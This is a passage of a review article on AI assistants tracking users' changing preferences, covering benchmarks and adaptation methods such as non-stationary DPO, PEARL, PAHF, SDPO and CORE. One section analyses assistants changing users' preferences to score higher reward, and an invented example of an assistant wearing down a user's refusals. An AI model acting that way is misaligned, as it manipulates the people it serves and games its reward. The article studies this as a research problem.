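Suppose nobody's preferences really changed and all ratings varied at random by the same typical amount. Enough variation to produce the 45.7% in the second row would produce only about 4% in the third and almost nothing in the fourth, so such noise could explain less than a quarter of the 17.5%.

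Careless participants could explain more. Someone who picked numbers at random would meet the three-point criterion for 77% of events, so if one participant in ten did this, they would add nearly eight percentage points. The surveys included attention checks, but these don't catch everyone.

Events that fell through would make a good comparison, because people rated the same preferences twice without having the experience in between. Li and colleagues left these events out of their estimate, but their published data could be used to make the comparison. If 10% of the events that fell through also met the criterion, the experiences would account for only about 7.5 points.

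Real changes may also be temporary. Someone just back from a hiking holiday may rate outdoor activity highly for a fortnight, then return to their usual rating. Excitement before an event could raise the first rating and make the second look like a loss of interest. Later surveys in the study covered the same preferences, so its data could show which changes lasted, but the 17.5% figure compares only two ratings.

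The participants were also an unusual group. Nearly all were under 40, 80% were single, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. Their lives may change faster than most people's. They also did not rate an assistant's answers, so the 17.5% does not measure the rate at which users change their minds about how an assistant should talk to them.

### Histories that belong to no one

Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) seem to offer larger-scale evidence in *PersonaMem-v3*. They analysed more than a million interactions with social media posts over 30 days and sorted 1,554 histories of interest in a topic into four types. Interest was reinforced in 77% of the histories, diminished in 13%, emerged in 8% and came in a short burst in 1%.

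The paper's 200 users are composites, although it describes them as real. Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues built the dataset from activity on a short-video platform and describe it in *GISTBench* (2026). To protect privacy, they put people with the same ten interests into groups of at least ten, pooled each group's interactions, shuffled them to break up patterns over time, and drew a random sample for each artificial user.

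A history made this way can't show how one person changed. If half of a group lost interest in cooking while the other half discovered it, the pooled interest would look steady. An apparent decline might come from the random sample, or from one very active person who went on holiday. Grouping people by shared interests also makes those interests more likely to keep recurring, which may help explain the 77%.

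Fostiropoulos and colleagues designed their data to test whether a model can identify someone's interests, and the mixing does little harm to that test. The four types are also a sensible list of what a system should look out for, but their percentages are not estimates of how often people's preferences change.

Even intact histories from a social media feed would be hard to interpret, because people can only watch what the platform shows them. If it stops recommending cooking videos, a user will watch fewer of them whether or not they still like cooking.

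### Judging an assistant that changes its user

If an assistant's answers can change what the user prefers, someone has to decide which preferences a reward model should use to judge those answers. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their framework, an action can affect both the world and the reward function the person uses to judge it.

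Suppose an assistant twice helps someone who is learning to program. At first, the person values an explanation at 5 and finished code at 3. If the assistant explains things the first time, these values stay the same. If it writes the code instead, the person loses interest in learning, and by the second time they value finished code at 9 and an explanation at 1.

| Preferences used to judge both answers | Explains twice | Writes the code twice |
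|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time | 5 + 5 = 10 | 3 + 9 = 12 |
| The user's earlier preferences | 5 + 5 = 10 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| The user's later preferences | 5 + 5 = 10 | 9 + 9 = 18 |

An assistant trained to satisfy the user at each moment scores higher by writing the code than by explaining. It loses 2 points on the first occasion but gains 4 on the second, because writing the code makes the user easier to please. The advantage is even larger if the choice is judged by the user's later preferences. Judging by earlier preferences favours explaining, and protects the user from having their preferences changed by the assistant.

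In the reverse case, a student starts out valuing finished code at 5 and explanations at 3, but would value explanations at 9 after some good teaching. If the assistant is judged by the student's earlier preferences, it must not teach. Most people would call the first change harmful and the second one education, but the numbers are the same in both cases, so we can't distinguish them by the arithmetic alone.

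There are several ways to avoid choosing between the earlier and the later preferences, and each has its own cost:

- **Consider only the next answer.** The assistant then has no reason to sacrifice satisfaction now in order to change the user. In the first example, it explains. But it can still change people by accident, and it won't teach the student either.
- **Use the preferences that the person would have had without the assistant's influence.** If a new job would have made the learner prefer finished code anyway, the assistant can adapt to that. But nobody can observe what the person would have been like, and other influences on them may be no better.
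- **Use the preferences that the person would endorse on reflection.** This could allow education and rule out manipulation, but someone has to decide which preferences those are.
- **Depart from a safe default only if every version of the person would approve.** If explaining is the default, the learner's earlier self vetoes the finished code. The assistant then does nothing new whenever the earlier and later selves disagree, which is exactly when the question arises.

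Carroll and colleagues compared eight such definitions of alignment and found that each either risks encouraging unwanted influence or makes the assistant too cautious.

Static reward models have an unexpected advantage here. A model frozen in January still scores December's answers by the user's January preferences, so an assistant can't earn a higher score by changing those preferences. Refitting the model to recent choices keeps it up to date, but it also rewards the assistant for successfully changing what the user prefers. This danger is greatest when training rewards satisfaction over many conversations. Most of the methods described so far score one answer at a time, so they give the assistant little incentive to plan such a change, though it could still cause one.

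### Do assistants already change what people want?

There is much less evidence than theory on how assistants change people's preferences. The effects of repeated use in *Tailored to you* suggest that people adapt to assistants, but they may have changed how they talk to a chatbot without changing what they prefer, and five days is too short to show lasting change. The higher ratings for flattering conversations in PRISM-X give developers an incentive to build assistants that flatter, but don't show that flattery makes people want more of it.

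*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) describes how an assistant's influence on a user could build up without anyone intending it. The assistant guesses what the user means beyond the literal message, and its answers based on those guesses stay in the conversation. Its later guesses then rely partly on earlier ones and less on the user's actual words. In Yao's example, an exhausted employee repeatedly says they don't want to write a report that night. The assistant knows the employee is afraid of losing their job, so it treats each refusal as a request for an easier way to finish. The employee eventually gives in, feels proud of the result and trusts the assistant more.

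The example is invented, and Yao presents no data. Yao also assumes that assistants choose whatever keeps people talking, but whether they do depends on how developers train them. Still, the mechanism is plausible for any system that feeds its own summaries of a user back into its prompt. If a profile includes the note "responds well to encouragement", the assistant will encourage that person more, and their polite replies will seem to confirm the note.

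A similar loop can make a preference appear to change when only the options on offer have changed. Suppose a personal reward model starts with a slight bias towards short answers. The assistant offers the user two short answers, the user picks one, and the model records the choice as evidence that the user prefers short answers. After a hundred rounds, the history seems to show a strong preference for brevity, even though the user was never offered a long answer. Showing a long answer now and then would test that preference, though the user would occasionally get an answthat doesn't suit them.

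To separate an assistant's influence from changes that would have happened anyway, researchers would need to randomly assign people to different assistants and measure the same preferences before and after. PRISM-X did not do this between its two rounds. It did record how much people used language models in 2023 and 2025 and what they said they wanted each time, so it could show whether heavy users changed more. But heavy users may also have changed jobs, taken up programming or thought harder about what they want from an AI, any of which could explain the difference.

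## Why models keep serving outdated preferences

An assistant can store what it has learned about a user in the weights of a reward model, in an estimate fitted to the user's choices, or in the text of past conversations. Frozen weights do not change when the user makes new choices. An estimate that averages all the choices still mostly reflects the old preference while the old choices outnumber the new ones. A language model can act on the old preference even when its prompt contains the whole history, including evidence of the change.

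### Weights frozen at training

A frozen reward model gets worse at predicting a user who changes. To see how soon this happens, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (*Moral Change or Noise?*, 2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 decisions each within two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the decision was difficult.

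Models trained on these choices had error rates 5% to 16% higher for people whose answers and decision rules were unstable than for stable people. Inconsistent people are hard to predict even on the first day, so this gap alone doesn't show that the models were out of date. But the errors for unstable people also grew over time, which a constant amount of noise wouldn't cause. Some participants had begun to consider fewer of the patients' characteristics. This could reflect a considered judgement or boredom with the task, but a model frozen after the first session wouldn't account for the change in either case.

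Retraining a whole reward model every time one user changes their mind is impractical. Methods that refit only a few weights per user avoid full retraining, but they can still be slow to detect a change.

### An average that old choices dominate

Suppose a user has picked the long answer over the short one 40 times, then comes to prefer short answers and picks them every time. If all choices count equally, the Bradley-Terry fit after n new choices gives

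$$P(\text{long preferred to short}) = \frac{40}{40+n}$$

After the user picks the short answer ten times in a row, the estimate for long answers is still 80%. It reaches 50% after 40 such choices, and the 41st puts short answers ahead. At one comparison a day, the assistant would keep favouring long answers for almost six weeks. The estimate would take 360 new choices to fall to 10%.

The average combines the person's earlier and later preferences, just as an ordinary reward model combines the preferences of two groups of users. Noise doesn't change the result much. If the user picks the preferred length only nine times in ten, both before and after the change, the totals still become equal after 40 new choices on average, since 36 + 0.1n = 4 + 0.9n when n is 40.

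After 400 long choices, the user would need 401 short ones. Giving recent choices more weight shortens the delay but lets more noise through.

Even a method designed to keep learning falls behind for a while when preferences change. *PREFER* (2026) describes a system that summarises reviews and learns which aspects a reader cares about. When a simulated reader's interest moved gradually from one aspect to another, the learned weights lagged because feedback arrived only after each summary. A version that chose review excerpts with some randomness recovered better than one that didn't, probably because it kept showing the reader material it currently rated low.

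### Six months of conversation in the prompt

A language model that reads the whole history can let one clear remark in November override a hundred from the spring, rather than averaging them. Li and colleagues built HorizonBench, the benchmark behind the 13-week survey of everyday preferences, to test whether models do this.

Real conversations don't record when a preference changed, so the researchers generated simulated ones. Their generator first sets a simulated user's preferences at each point over six months, then has a language model write conversations to match. Each life event has a 15% chance, based on the survey, of changing two to five related preferences together. The user mentions the event without stating the new preferences, although later conversations may reveal them. An average history has about 4,300 turns and 163,000 tokens.

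In one history, a restaurant owner going through a break-up asks for comfort and says they like stories and imagery. Over the next two months, which include a fire at the restaurant and a heritage award, the owner comes to prefer step-by-step plans. In December, the day before a radio debate, they ask for a "confidence jolt". The model must choose from five replies: a story about a lone advocate walking through the city at dawn, a three-step plan, questions for reflection, a list of quick tips, and some sympathetic words. The correct choice is the plan, but the story matches the owner's earlier preference.

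The November 2026 version of the benchmark has 4,245 such questions from 360 simulated users, and 59% of them concern a preference that has changed. Of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5 did best with 52.8%. Ten scored below 20%, the rate for random guessing. All 25 were less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by 2.7 percentage points on average. When the old value was among the options, it made up 29.2% of wrong answers, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly across the four wrong options.

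### How much of the failure comes from old preferences

The models' low scores have little to do with outdated preferences. On questions about changed preferences, average accuracy was 25.1%. Out of 100 such questions, the models chose the old value about 22 times and another wrong answer about 53 times. If their 75 errors were spread evenly across the wrong answers, they would have chosen the old value about 19 times, so a bias towards it explains only about three of those errors. Accuracy on unchanged preferences was just 27.9%, so the models had great trouble identifying what the user wanted even when nothing had changed.

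The share of errors in which the tested models chose the old value also depends on which model wrote the questions. It was 38.2% on questions written by OpenAI's o3, but only 25.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash's. The last two wrote three quarters of the benchmark, and on their questions the tested models chose the old value hardly more often than any other wrong answer. The accuracy gap is more consistent, at 2.5 to 2.9 points for all three question writers.

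Scores below chance come from the way Li and colleagues selected the questions. They kept a question only if five language models all answered it wrongly without the full history. Some filter of this kind is necessary. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Natural Personalization* that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could answer 56% of their four-option questions about users' preferences without seeing any conversation. But HorizonBench's filter removed 91% of the candidate questions. In the rest, the correct reply tends to look less appealing than the others to anyone who doesn't know the user. A model that ignores the history and picks the most generally attractive reply will therefore do worse than one that guesses at random. GPT-5 mini scored 13.3% even on unchanged preferences, which had no old value to mislead it.

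With a looser filter, which allowed up to two of the five models to answer correctly, average accuracy was 38.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 73.7%. The gap between changed and unchanged preferences was about the same, at 2.5 points, but models chose the old value in 54.3% of their errors. In another version, where users had expressed the preference within the previous two weeks, the gap was 5.7 points and models chose the old value in 47.7% of their errors. Models do seem to favour outdated preferences, but the size of the effect depends so much on the choice of questions that neither 29% nor 54% is a reliable estimate of how often an assistant would make this mistake in ordinary use.

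The intended answers are also open to question, since a heritage award need not make anyone prefer plans to stories. For 60 questions, three annotators read the old preference and what the user had said about the life event, then chose the value that would describe the user afterwards. The majority chose the intended value 86.7% of the time, so most questions have a defensible answer.

However, the annotators had an easier task than the models. They didn't have to find the event in six months of conversation, and being asked about the user "after the event" may have suggested to them that something had changed, which an assistant has to judge for itself. In the survey, fewer than one event in five came with large changes in several related preferences, so for real people the old preference is usually still a good guess after a life event. An assistant that guessed a new preference after every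 life event would often be wrong, and asking the user might be better than guessing.

### Telling the model that something changed

Li and colleagues then tested two newer models on 200 of the questions, using three versions of the history. The first was the complete history. The second contained only the conversations that expressed the old preference, mentioned the life event or expressed the new preference. In the third, the user said what had changed and what they now preferred, in one sentence added to the life-event conversation.

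| Accuracy | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations, change stated | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations cut the typical prompt from 117,000 tokens to 5,300 but didn't help either model, so the length of the history was not the main obstacle. Stating the change raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11. Both models were much better at using information about a change than at inferring it.

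Part of Gemini's gain may be unrelated to the sentence's content. When the researchers instead added a remark about clearing out an email inbox, Gemini's accuracy rose by 4.6 points, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed. GPT-6 Astra still got half of the questions wrong when given the user's exact current preference, so failure to detect the change can't be its only problem.

Repeating the new value didn't reliably help the 25 models in the main test either. In about two thirds of the histories, the new value came up more often than the old one. On questions written by o3, average accuracy was 20.8% in those histories and 34.4% in histories where the old value came up more often. The pattern was similar for Claude Sonnet 4.5's questions and slightly reversed for Gemini 3 Flash's.

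### Why search misses the evidence

Rereading months of conversation for every request takes a lot of computation, so many assistants search the history and read only the passages that seem relevant. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the history with ten turns, selected by shared keywords, similarity of meaning or date. All three methods made the models less accurate on changed preferences. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 52.1% to between 40.3% and 42.8%. Across the models tested, the share of errors in which the model gave the old preference rose from about 30% to between 37% and 47%.

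Similarity search turns the request and every past message into vectors and returns the messages whose vectors are closest to the request's. The restaurant owner's request for confidence resembles the break-up conversation, in which they asked for comfort and praised the stories, but not a message about a fire. Similarly, a message about a medical diagnosis doesn't resemble a question about tone, even if the diagnosis is why the user now wants a different tone. The search is therefore likely to find the old preference and miss the reason to doubt it. In HorizonBench, keyword search found the life-event conversation for 18.5% of questions, while picking turns at random would have found it for 22.1%.

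Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy fell from 58.0% to 42.0% when it had to answer from its own notes on the relevant conversations, even though it had been told to record any preference that had changed and why. When taking notes, a model has to recognise a changed preference while reading about the event that caused it, before it sees the user's question.

Search is much more useful when preferences stay the same, because the old statement is still correct. Guo and colleagues studied fixed preferences with RealPref, a benchmark of 100 simulated users with 1,300 preferences. Some users state a preference outright, while others only imply it, for example by complaining about the gym in one conversation and praising a dance class in a later one. People who read the relevant conversations could identify the implied preferences 96% to 98% of the time. Yet GPT-5's answers suited users less well when preferences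 were implied, and less well as the history grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. Moving the unrelated conversations to the end lowered its scores further, even though the total length stayed the same, so distance from the evidence mattered as well as the amount of text.

Adding the five most similar past turns to the prompt improved the answers, and for GPT-5 a one-sentence reminder to recall the user's preferences worked about as well until the history became extremely long. This suggests that models often fail to search for preferences they could find. The contrasting HorizonBench result isn't directly comparable, though, because Guo and colleagues added the retrieved text to the full history, whereas Li and colleagues replaced the history with it, which also removed evidence the models might have used.

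Search can return outdated information even when the history states the new value clearly. Murshed (2026) tested this in *StaleBench* with facts about public figures, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for. Statements about his old and new teams match the question equally well, because both name him and the question mentions neither team. Across 468 such facts, similarity search ranked an outdated statement first 53% of the time, and keyword search 59% of the time.

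Sorting the top two results by date put the current statement first 92.5% of the time. But an outdated version was still among the first five results for 97% of questions, and one of the two language models that read the results answered less accurately after the sorting. Sorting by date also doesn't help if the user has never stated the new preference, as in many of HorizonBench's histories.

### Having the evidence and not using it

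In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested changes that can be inferred more directly by common sense. In their main example, a user who cycles to work every day mentions months later that they have broken a leg. They never say that they've stopped cycling, but an assistant planning their commute should infer that they have. The benchmark has three questions about each of its 400 scenarios, which are each hidden in about 150,000 tokens of conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest among the ordinary language models, at 55.2% overall.

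| Type of question | The same fact changes, such as a move to a new city | One change rules out something else, such as a broken leg and cycling |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Assumes the old situation: suggest a new cycling route to work | 30% | 14% |
| Ordinary request: how should I get to the office tomorrow? | 71% | 55% |

Gemini could usually tell that something was out of date when asked directly, but it often accepted questions that assumed the old situation. A broken leg is much stronger evidence against cycling than a heritage award is against stories, so these failures are harder to excuse than those on HorizonBench. Some scenarios are less clear, however. In one, the model has to infer from a bark scorpion in a user's boot that the user has left Portland.

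The questions that assume the old situation are also less realistic than they look, because Chao and colleagues wrote them from the viewpoint of someone who didn't know it had changed. If the user asked for a cycling route, the request would be new evidence that the leg had healed, and the sensible response would be to check.

The researchers also examined LightMem, a system that stores facts from conversations and retrieves them later. Its search found the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions, a much better result than in HorizonBench, but its answer was still wrong in 56.1% of those cases. It was wrong on 99% of the questions that assumed the old situation. When new evidence arrived, LightMem usually had the outdated entry available for comparison, but marked only 3.3% of such entries for updating. Both versions therefore stayed in memory, and the old one ranked first at least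 84% of the time for both types of question.

LightMem ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so it might do better with a stronger model. But the way it stored information was clearly part of the problem. Chao and colleagues used the same model to build a prototype that, as soon as new information arrives, determines which old entries are still valid. The prototype scored 68.0%, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o-mini reading the conversations directly. Most of this gain came from direct questions and false assumptions. On ordinary requests, it scored only 32% and 43%, well below Gemini.

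Measurements inside two Qwen3.5 models may explain why reading the whole history isn't enough. Language models draw on earlier text through a mechanism called attention, and Chao and colleagues measured how much of it linked the question, the old conversation and the new one. When processing the question, the models attended to both conversations, and correct answers tended to go with relatively more attention to the new one. But when processing the new conversation, they attended very little to the old one. The models showed little sign of updating their representation of the user when they read the new conversation, and seemed to weigh the two conversations only once they had a question to answer. If so, the wording of the question could easily lead them to favour the old situation. The samples were small, and attention doesn't prove what caused an answer, but this explanation would fit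 Gemini's trouble with misleading questions.

An assistant that remembers a user's preferences can perform worse than one with no memory once those preferences reverse. *TEPA* (2026) tested agents that received fresh feedback contradicting a stored profile. After a full reversal, an agent whose memory only added new entries succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% for an agent with no memory. The memory search kept returning the old profile because it was still about the right subject.

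## Methods that revise what they have learned about a user

### Counting old choices for less

An assistant can let go of an outdated preference by giving older choices less weight. Suppose each choice counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it. A user picks the long answer 40 times, then switches to short answers. After n short choices, the total weights are

$$\text{short: } \frac{1-0.9^{n}}{0.1} \qquad\quad \text{long: } 0.9^{n}\cdot\frac{1-0.9^{40}}{0.1}$$

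Short answers take the lead at the seventh choice, with a weighted total of 5.2 against 4.7 for long answers. With equal weights, this took 41 choices. A longer history no longer slows the switch, since seven choices of short answers are also enough after 400 choices of long ones.

The price is a noisier estimate. With a discount factor of γ, the estimate is never more precise than an ordinary average of

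$$\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

choices, where the w's are the weights. When γ is 0.9, that is 19 choices, however many the user has made. For someone who picks long and short answers equally often, the standard error is about 0.11, compared with 0.08 for 40 equally weighted choices. A user who picks long answers 60% of the time would look like someone who prefers short ones about a fifth of the time, instead of a tenth.

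Changing the discount factor reduces one problem but worsens the other. With γ at 0.97, the estimate can use evidence equivalent to 66 choices, but after a long history it takes 23 new choices to switch. The amount of evidence, measured in choices, is always about 2.9 times the delay.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, built this kind of discounting into preference training at an early stage. Their method, non-stationary DPO, multiplies each comparison's loss by a factor that depends on its age:

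$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma(h_i)$$

Here t_i is the time of the comparison, T is the present, and h_i is the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss. To simulate drift, the researchers spread comparisons over 100 time steps and labelled them with one reward model before a certain step and another after it. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, non-stationary DPO was up to 20 points more accurate than ordinary DPO. In another test, survey opinions drifted gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Non-stationary DPO scored above 60%, compared with around 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the time step to the prompt instead of discounting hardly helped. Discounting did not hurt performance when preferences stayed the same.

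These datasets were large enough to leave plenty of evidence after discounting. The test with two reward models had 10,000 comparisons, about 100 per time step, and a γ of 0.95 left the equivalent of nearly 4,000. One person might supply a few dozen in total. The method also tracks drift across a whole population, not in any one user.

Choosing γ is also difficult because, in Son and colleagues' analysis, the right value depends on how much preferences will change in total, which nobody knows beforehand. In one set of experiments, they calculated γ from the date of the switch, which a real system wouldn't know. In a simpler simulation, though, any value from 0.5 to 0.9 led to about the same final accuracy.

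### Forgetting only where predictions fail

Discounting forgets everything at the same rate, but a user who starts wanting shorter answers probably still wants them to be accurate. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, therefore try to forget selectively. Their system chooses one of several ready-made answers, and the user rates only that one. For each user, it keeps a running average e of how far its predictions miss:

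$$e_{\text{new}} = 0.3\,e_{\text{old}} + 0.7\,\big|\text{rating}-\text{prediction}\big|$$

It then shows the answer with the highest value of

$$\text{predicted rating} + 4\,e\,s$$

where s is its uncertainty about answers of that kind. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1 and e is 0.05. If a prediction misses by 0.5, e jumps to 0.365, and the bonus for an answer with an s of 0.1 rises from 0.02 to 0.15. The system starts trying answers it had stopped showing. When an error is larger than the user's average, it also raises s again for similar answers and leaves its confidence about other kinds alone.

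A test of PEARL on PRISM inverted all the ratings of half of the users, so that their favourite answers became their worst. The answers PEARL chose then had an average rating of 0.641, or 0.616 without its selective part. The best method that considered only a recent window of data scored 0.560, and a frozen model scored 0.541, no better than picking at random. A perfect selector would have scored 0.875. When preferences stayed the same, PEARL scored 0.681, and a version that never explored scored 0.684.

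However, the experiment can't show that PEARL preserves preferences that still hold, because a user whose ratings are all inverted has kept no old preferences. PEARL also applies selective forgetting only to its confidence, not to the preferences themselves. Its predictions come from a small network that retrains on at most the 2,000 most recent interactions, which is again uniform forgetting.

PEARL raises its uncertainty after about 40% of interactions, so a rise is hardly a reliable sign that the user has changed. But a false alarm does little harm, because the system only tries a few more alternatives and doesn't rewrite a profile.

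### Asking first and accepting corrections

A system that stores preferences as text can replace a single outdated line. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, describe an agent, PAHF, that keeps a separate set of short notes for each user and works in three steps:

1. It searches the notes for anything relevant to the request. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't help, it asks the user and saves the reply.
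2. It acts on the request, using the notes and any reply.
3. If the user objects to the result, a language model judges whether the objection contains a preference worth keeping. The agent then rewrites the most similar note, or adds a new one if none is similar enough.

In the paper's main example, the agent learns that Kate's favourite drink is Coke. When it brings her a Coke while she is sleepy, she says she prefers tea when she's sleepy, and the agent records the exception. Later, it brings her tea when she is sleepy, but she now wants coffee, so it updates the note.

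Questions alone can't catch the last change. Once the agent has a clear note, the request no longer seems ambiguous, so it stops asking. Liang and colleagues prove that without corrections, mistakes can keep growing in proportion to the number of tasks. With both questions and corrections, the expected number of mistakes is, up to a constant factor, at most

$$K + \frac{\text{number of ambiguous tasks}}{m^{k}}$$

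where K is the number of times preferences change, and the agent asks k questions with m equally likely answers. With two changes, 20 ambiguous tasks and one four-way question each time, this comes to 2 + 20/4 = 7. The proof assumes that the user corrects the first mistake after every change and that one correction is enough to fix the notes.

The experiments used 40 simulated users who asked a household robot to fetch or put away objects, and 20 who shopped online. The agent first learned each user's preferences and took a test without feedback. The researchers then replaced each user's profile with a changed one, let the agent learn from the user again, and repeated the test. The table shows how many tasks the agent got right.

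| | Household, before | Household, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after the change than an agent with no memory. Most of the adaptation came from corrections, and adding questions raised the final score by only 0.5 points. Questions were more useful at the start, when they prevented some wrong guesses. The shopping results are harder to interpret, because every agent with a memory did much better after the change than before it. Even the agent that only asked questions improved by more than 20 points, so the new profiles may have been easier to learn.

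### Updating on a user's newest writing

Kim and Kim tested their method on changes that nobody scripted. Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, give each user an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a shared language model. New texts by the user arrive in batches, and the method scores each one to decide whether to train on it:

$$S = \log\frac{p_{\text{base}}}{p_{\text{user}}} + \log p_{\text{base}}$$

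Here p_base is the probability of the text under the shared model, and p_user is its probability with the user's adapter. Both logarithms are averaged over the tokens. The first term is high when the adapter predicts the text worse than the shared model does, which suggests that the user is writing in a new way. The second term is meant to exclude garbled text.

Suppose the shared model gives each of two reviews an average log-probability of −2.0, and the adapted model gives them −1.5 and −2.3. Their scores are −2.5 and −1.7, so the second, less familiar review ranks higher. A garbled review that gets −6.0 from the shared model and −6.5 from the adapted model scores −5.5 and comes last. But a bland review that gets −1.0 from both models scores −1.0 and comes first, although it contains nothing new.

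The adapter trains on the top 30% of each batch. The method then rescores these texts and any it saved earlier, and keeps up to 50 that the adapter still predicts poorly. To write something new, it looks for up to two saved texts that closely match the request. If it finds any, it averages the next-token probabilities with and without them in the prompt. The saved texts can therefore preserve details that the adapter hasn't learned.

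Kim and Kim tested SPRInG on abstracts by 100 researchers and product reviews by 100 Amazon customers, sorted by date into five periods. On abstracts, SPRInG's average word overlap with the real text (ROUGE-1) was 0.350, compared with 0.337 for the best competing method and 0.301 without personalisation. On reviews, the corresponding scores were 0.326, 0.312 and 0.302.

Selecting texts helped less than these results suggest. With the adapter alone, training on the top 30% of texts scored 0.324 on abstracts, compared with 0.300 for training on all of them. A random 30% scored 0.312, so half of the gain came from training on fewer texts. On reviews, the top 30% beat a random 30% by only 0.001. Retrieving saved texts helped more, raising the score on abstracts from 0.324 to 0.351.

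The score also doesn't show whether a user has changed. Because it ranks the texts within a batch, the adapter trains on 30% of them even when the user's habits are stable. The researchers acknowledge that a passing interest or a sudden change of topic can look like drift. A scientist who moves from proteins to climate models will use different words, but may want the same kind of help from an assistant.

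### Learning from the next message

People often react to an answer without rating it, for example by asking for a shorter version. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use these reactions as training data. Their method, SDPO, takes the model's answer and the user's next message, then asks how likely each token of the answer would have been if the model had seen that message beforehand:

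$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x,\,o,\,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x,\,y_{<i})}$$

Here x is the conversation so far, y is the answer and o is the user's next message. Suppose an email draft begins with "Hey", which had a probability of 0.20, and the user then asks for a formal tone. If the probability falls to 0.02 when that request is added to the context, A is ln 0.1, or −2.3, and training makes "Hey" less likely. When the next message is about something else, such as a multiplication problem, the probabilities barely change, so the model learns almost nothing.

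In tests with simulated users, SDPO adapted quickly. For a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries, a judge model preferred the adapted model's answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. When the researchers reversed a user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its style.

Another test introduced three preferences one after the other, with 500 interactions for each. The model learned the later ones without losing the earlier ones, which is the most direct evidence from any of these methods that learning a new preference needn't erase those that still hold. But the researchers chose preferences that were compatible with one another, and Claude Haiku 4.5 both played the user and judged the answers. A harder test would reverse one of the three preferences and check whether the model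 still followed the other two.

SDPO has no separate step for deciding whether a reaction reflects a lasting preference. When someone who usually writes casually asks for one formal letter, the request changes the weights in the same way as a complaint about the assistant's usual style. A single update may have little effect, but a week of similar requests for job applications could have a large one. The model cannot learn to reserve a formal tone for work emails unless the conversation makes clear which messages are work emails.

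After training on 14,000 real conversations from many different users, an 8-billion-parameter model's score on AlpacaEval, a general test of answer quality, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. This is some evidence that a model can learn from users' ordinary replies, though it does not show that the model can personalise its answers.

### Revise, wait or ignore

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, make the missing decision explicit. Their system, CORE, divides a user's profile into categories such as diet, budget and length of explanations, and stores a probability for each possible value. When the user says something, it estimates whether the remark is relevant to a category, how ambiguous it is, and how much it conflicts with the stored belief. It then does one of three things:

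- **Commit:** revise the profile, because the remark clearly expresses a lasting preference.
- **Defer:** leave the profile alone for now, because the remark may matter but is still unclear.
- **Ignore:** leave the profile alone, because the remark is irrelevant or plainly temporary.

If it commits, the new probability of each value v is

$$b_{\text{new}}(v) \propto b_{\text{old}}(v)\,\exp\big(g\,\Delta(v)\big)$$

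where Δ(v) measures how strongly the remark supports v, and g, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the revision. Suppose the profile gives an 80% chance that a user wants concise explanations and 20% that they want detailed ones. A remark with a Δ of +1 for detailed and −1 for concise raises the 20% to 40% if g is 0.5, and to 65% if g is 1. If the system defers or ignores the remark, g is 0 and nothing changes.

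To test this, the researchers generated dialogues in which a user states a preference, makes vague or temporary remarks, and then comes under pressure to give the preference up, for example from an authority figure. CORE kept to the original preference in 80.8% of cases, compared with 71.9% for RLPA, the profile-writing method described earlier. Removing the three-way decision raised the rate of unjustified revisions from 11.3% to 22.9%.

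A system could score well on such a test by never revising anything, so it is also important to test how it responds when users change their minds. When a user clearly announced a lasting change, CORE switched to the new preference at once. It waited for confirmation when the announcement was tentative, and kept the old preference when the change applied to only one task. Eight trained evaluators also compared pairs of 12-turn conversations without knowing which system produced which, and preferred CORE in 62 of 96 cases and RLPA in 22. The conversations used prepared scenarios, so the evaluators were not judging how well an assistant had learned their own preferences.

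Zhang and colleagues warn that CORE may adapt late when people express a real change only weakly. One reason is that CORE has no long-term store for deferred remarks. It can reconsider them while the earlier dialogue is still available, but ten weak hints spread over ten weeks may never lead to a revision.

### What counts as evidence of change

The methods differ most in what can trigger a revision, and this also affects how easily a one-off request can mislead them.

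| Method | Sign of a change | Protection against one-off requests | Protection for what still holds | Changes in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-stationary DPO | Recent choices that differ from old ones | Averaging | None, as everything fades equally | Switched reward models, blended survey opinions |
| PEARL | A rating far from the prediction | Tries alternatives first | Confidence falls only for similar answers | Real people's ratings, artificially inverted |
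| PAHF | The user's objection | A model judges what to save | Other notes stay as they are | Simulated users with swapped profiles |
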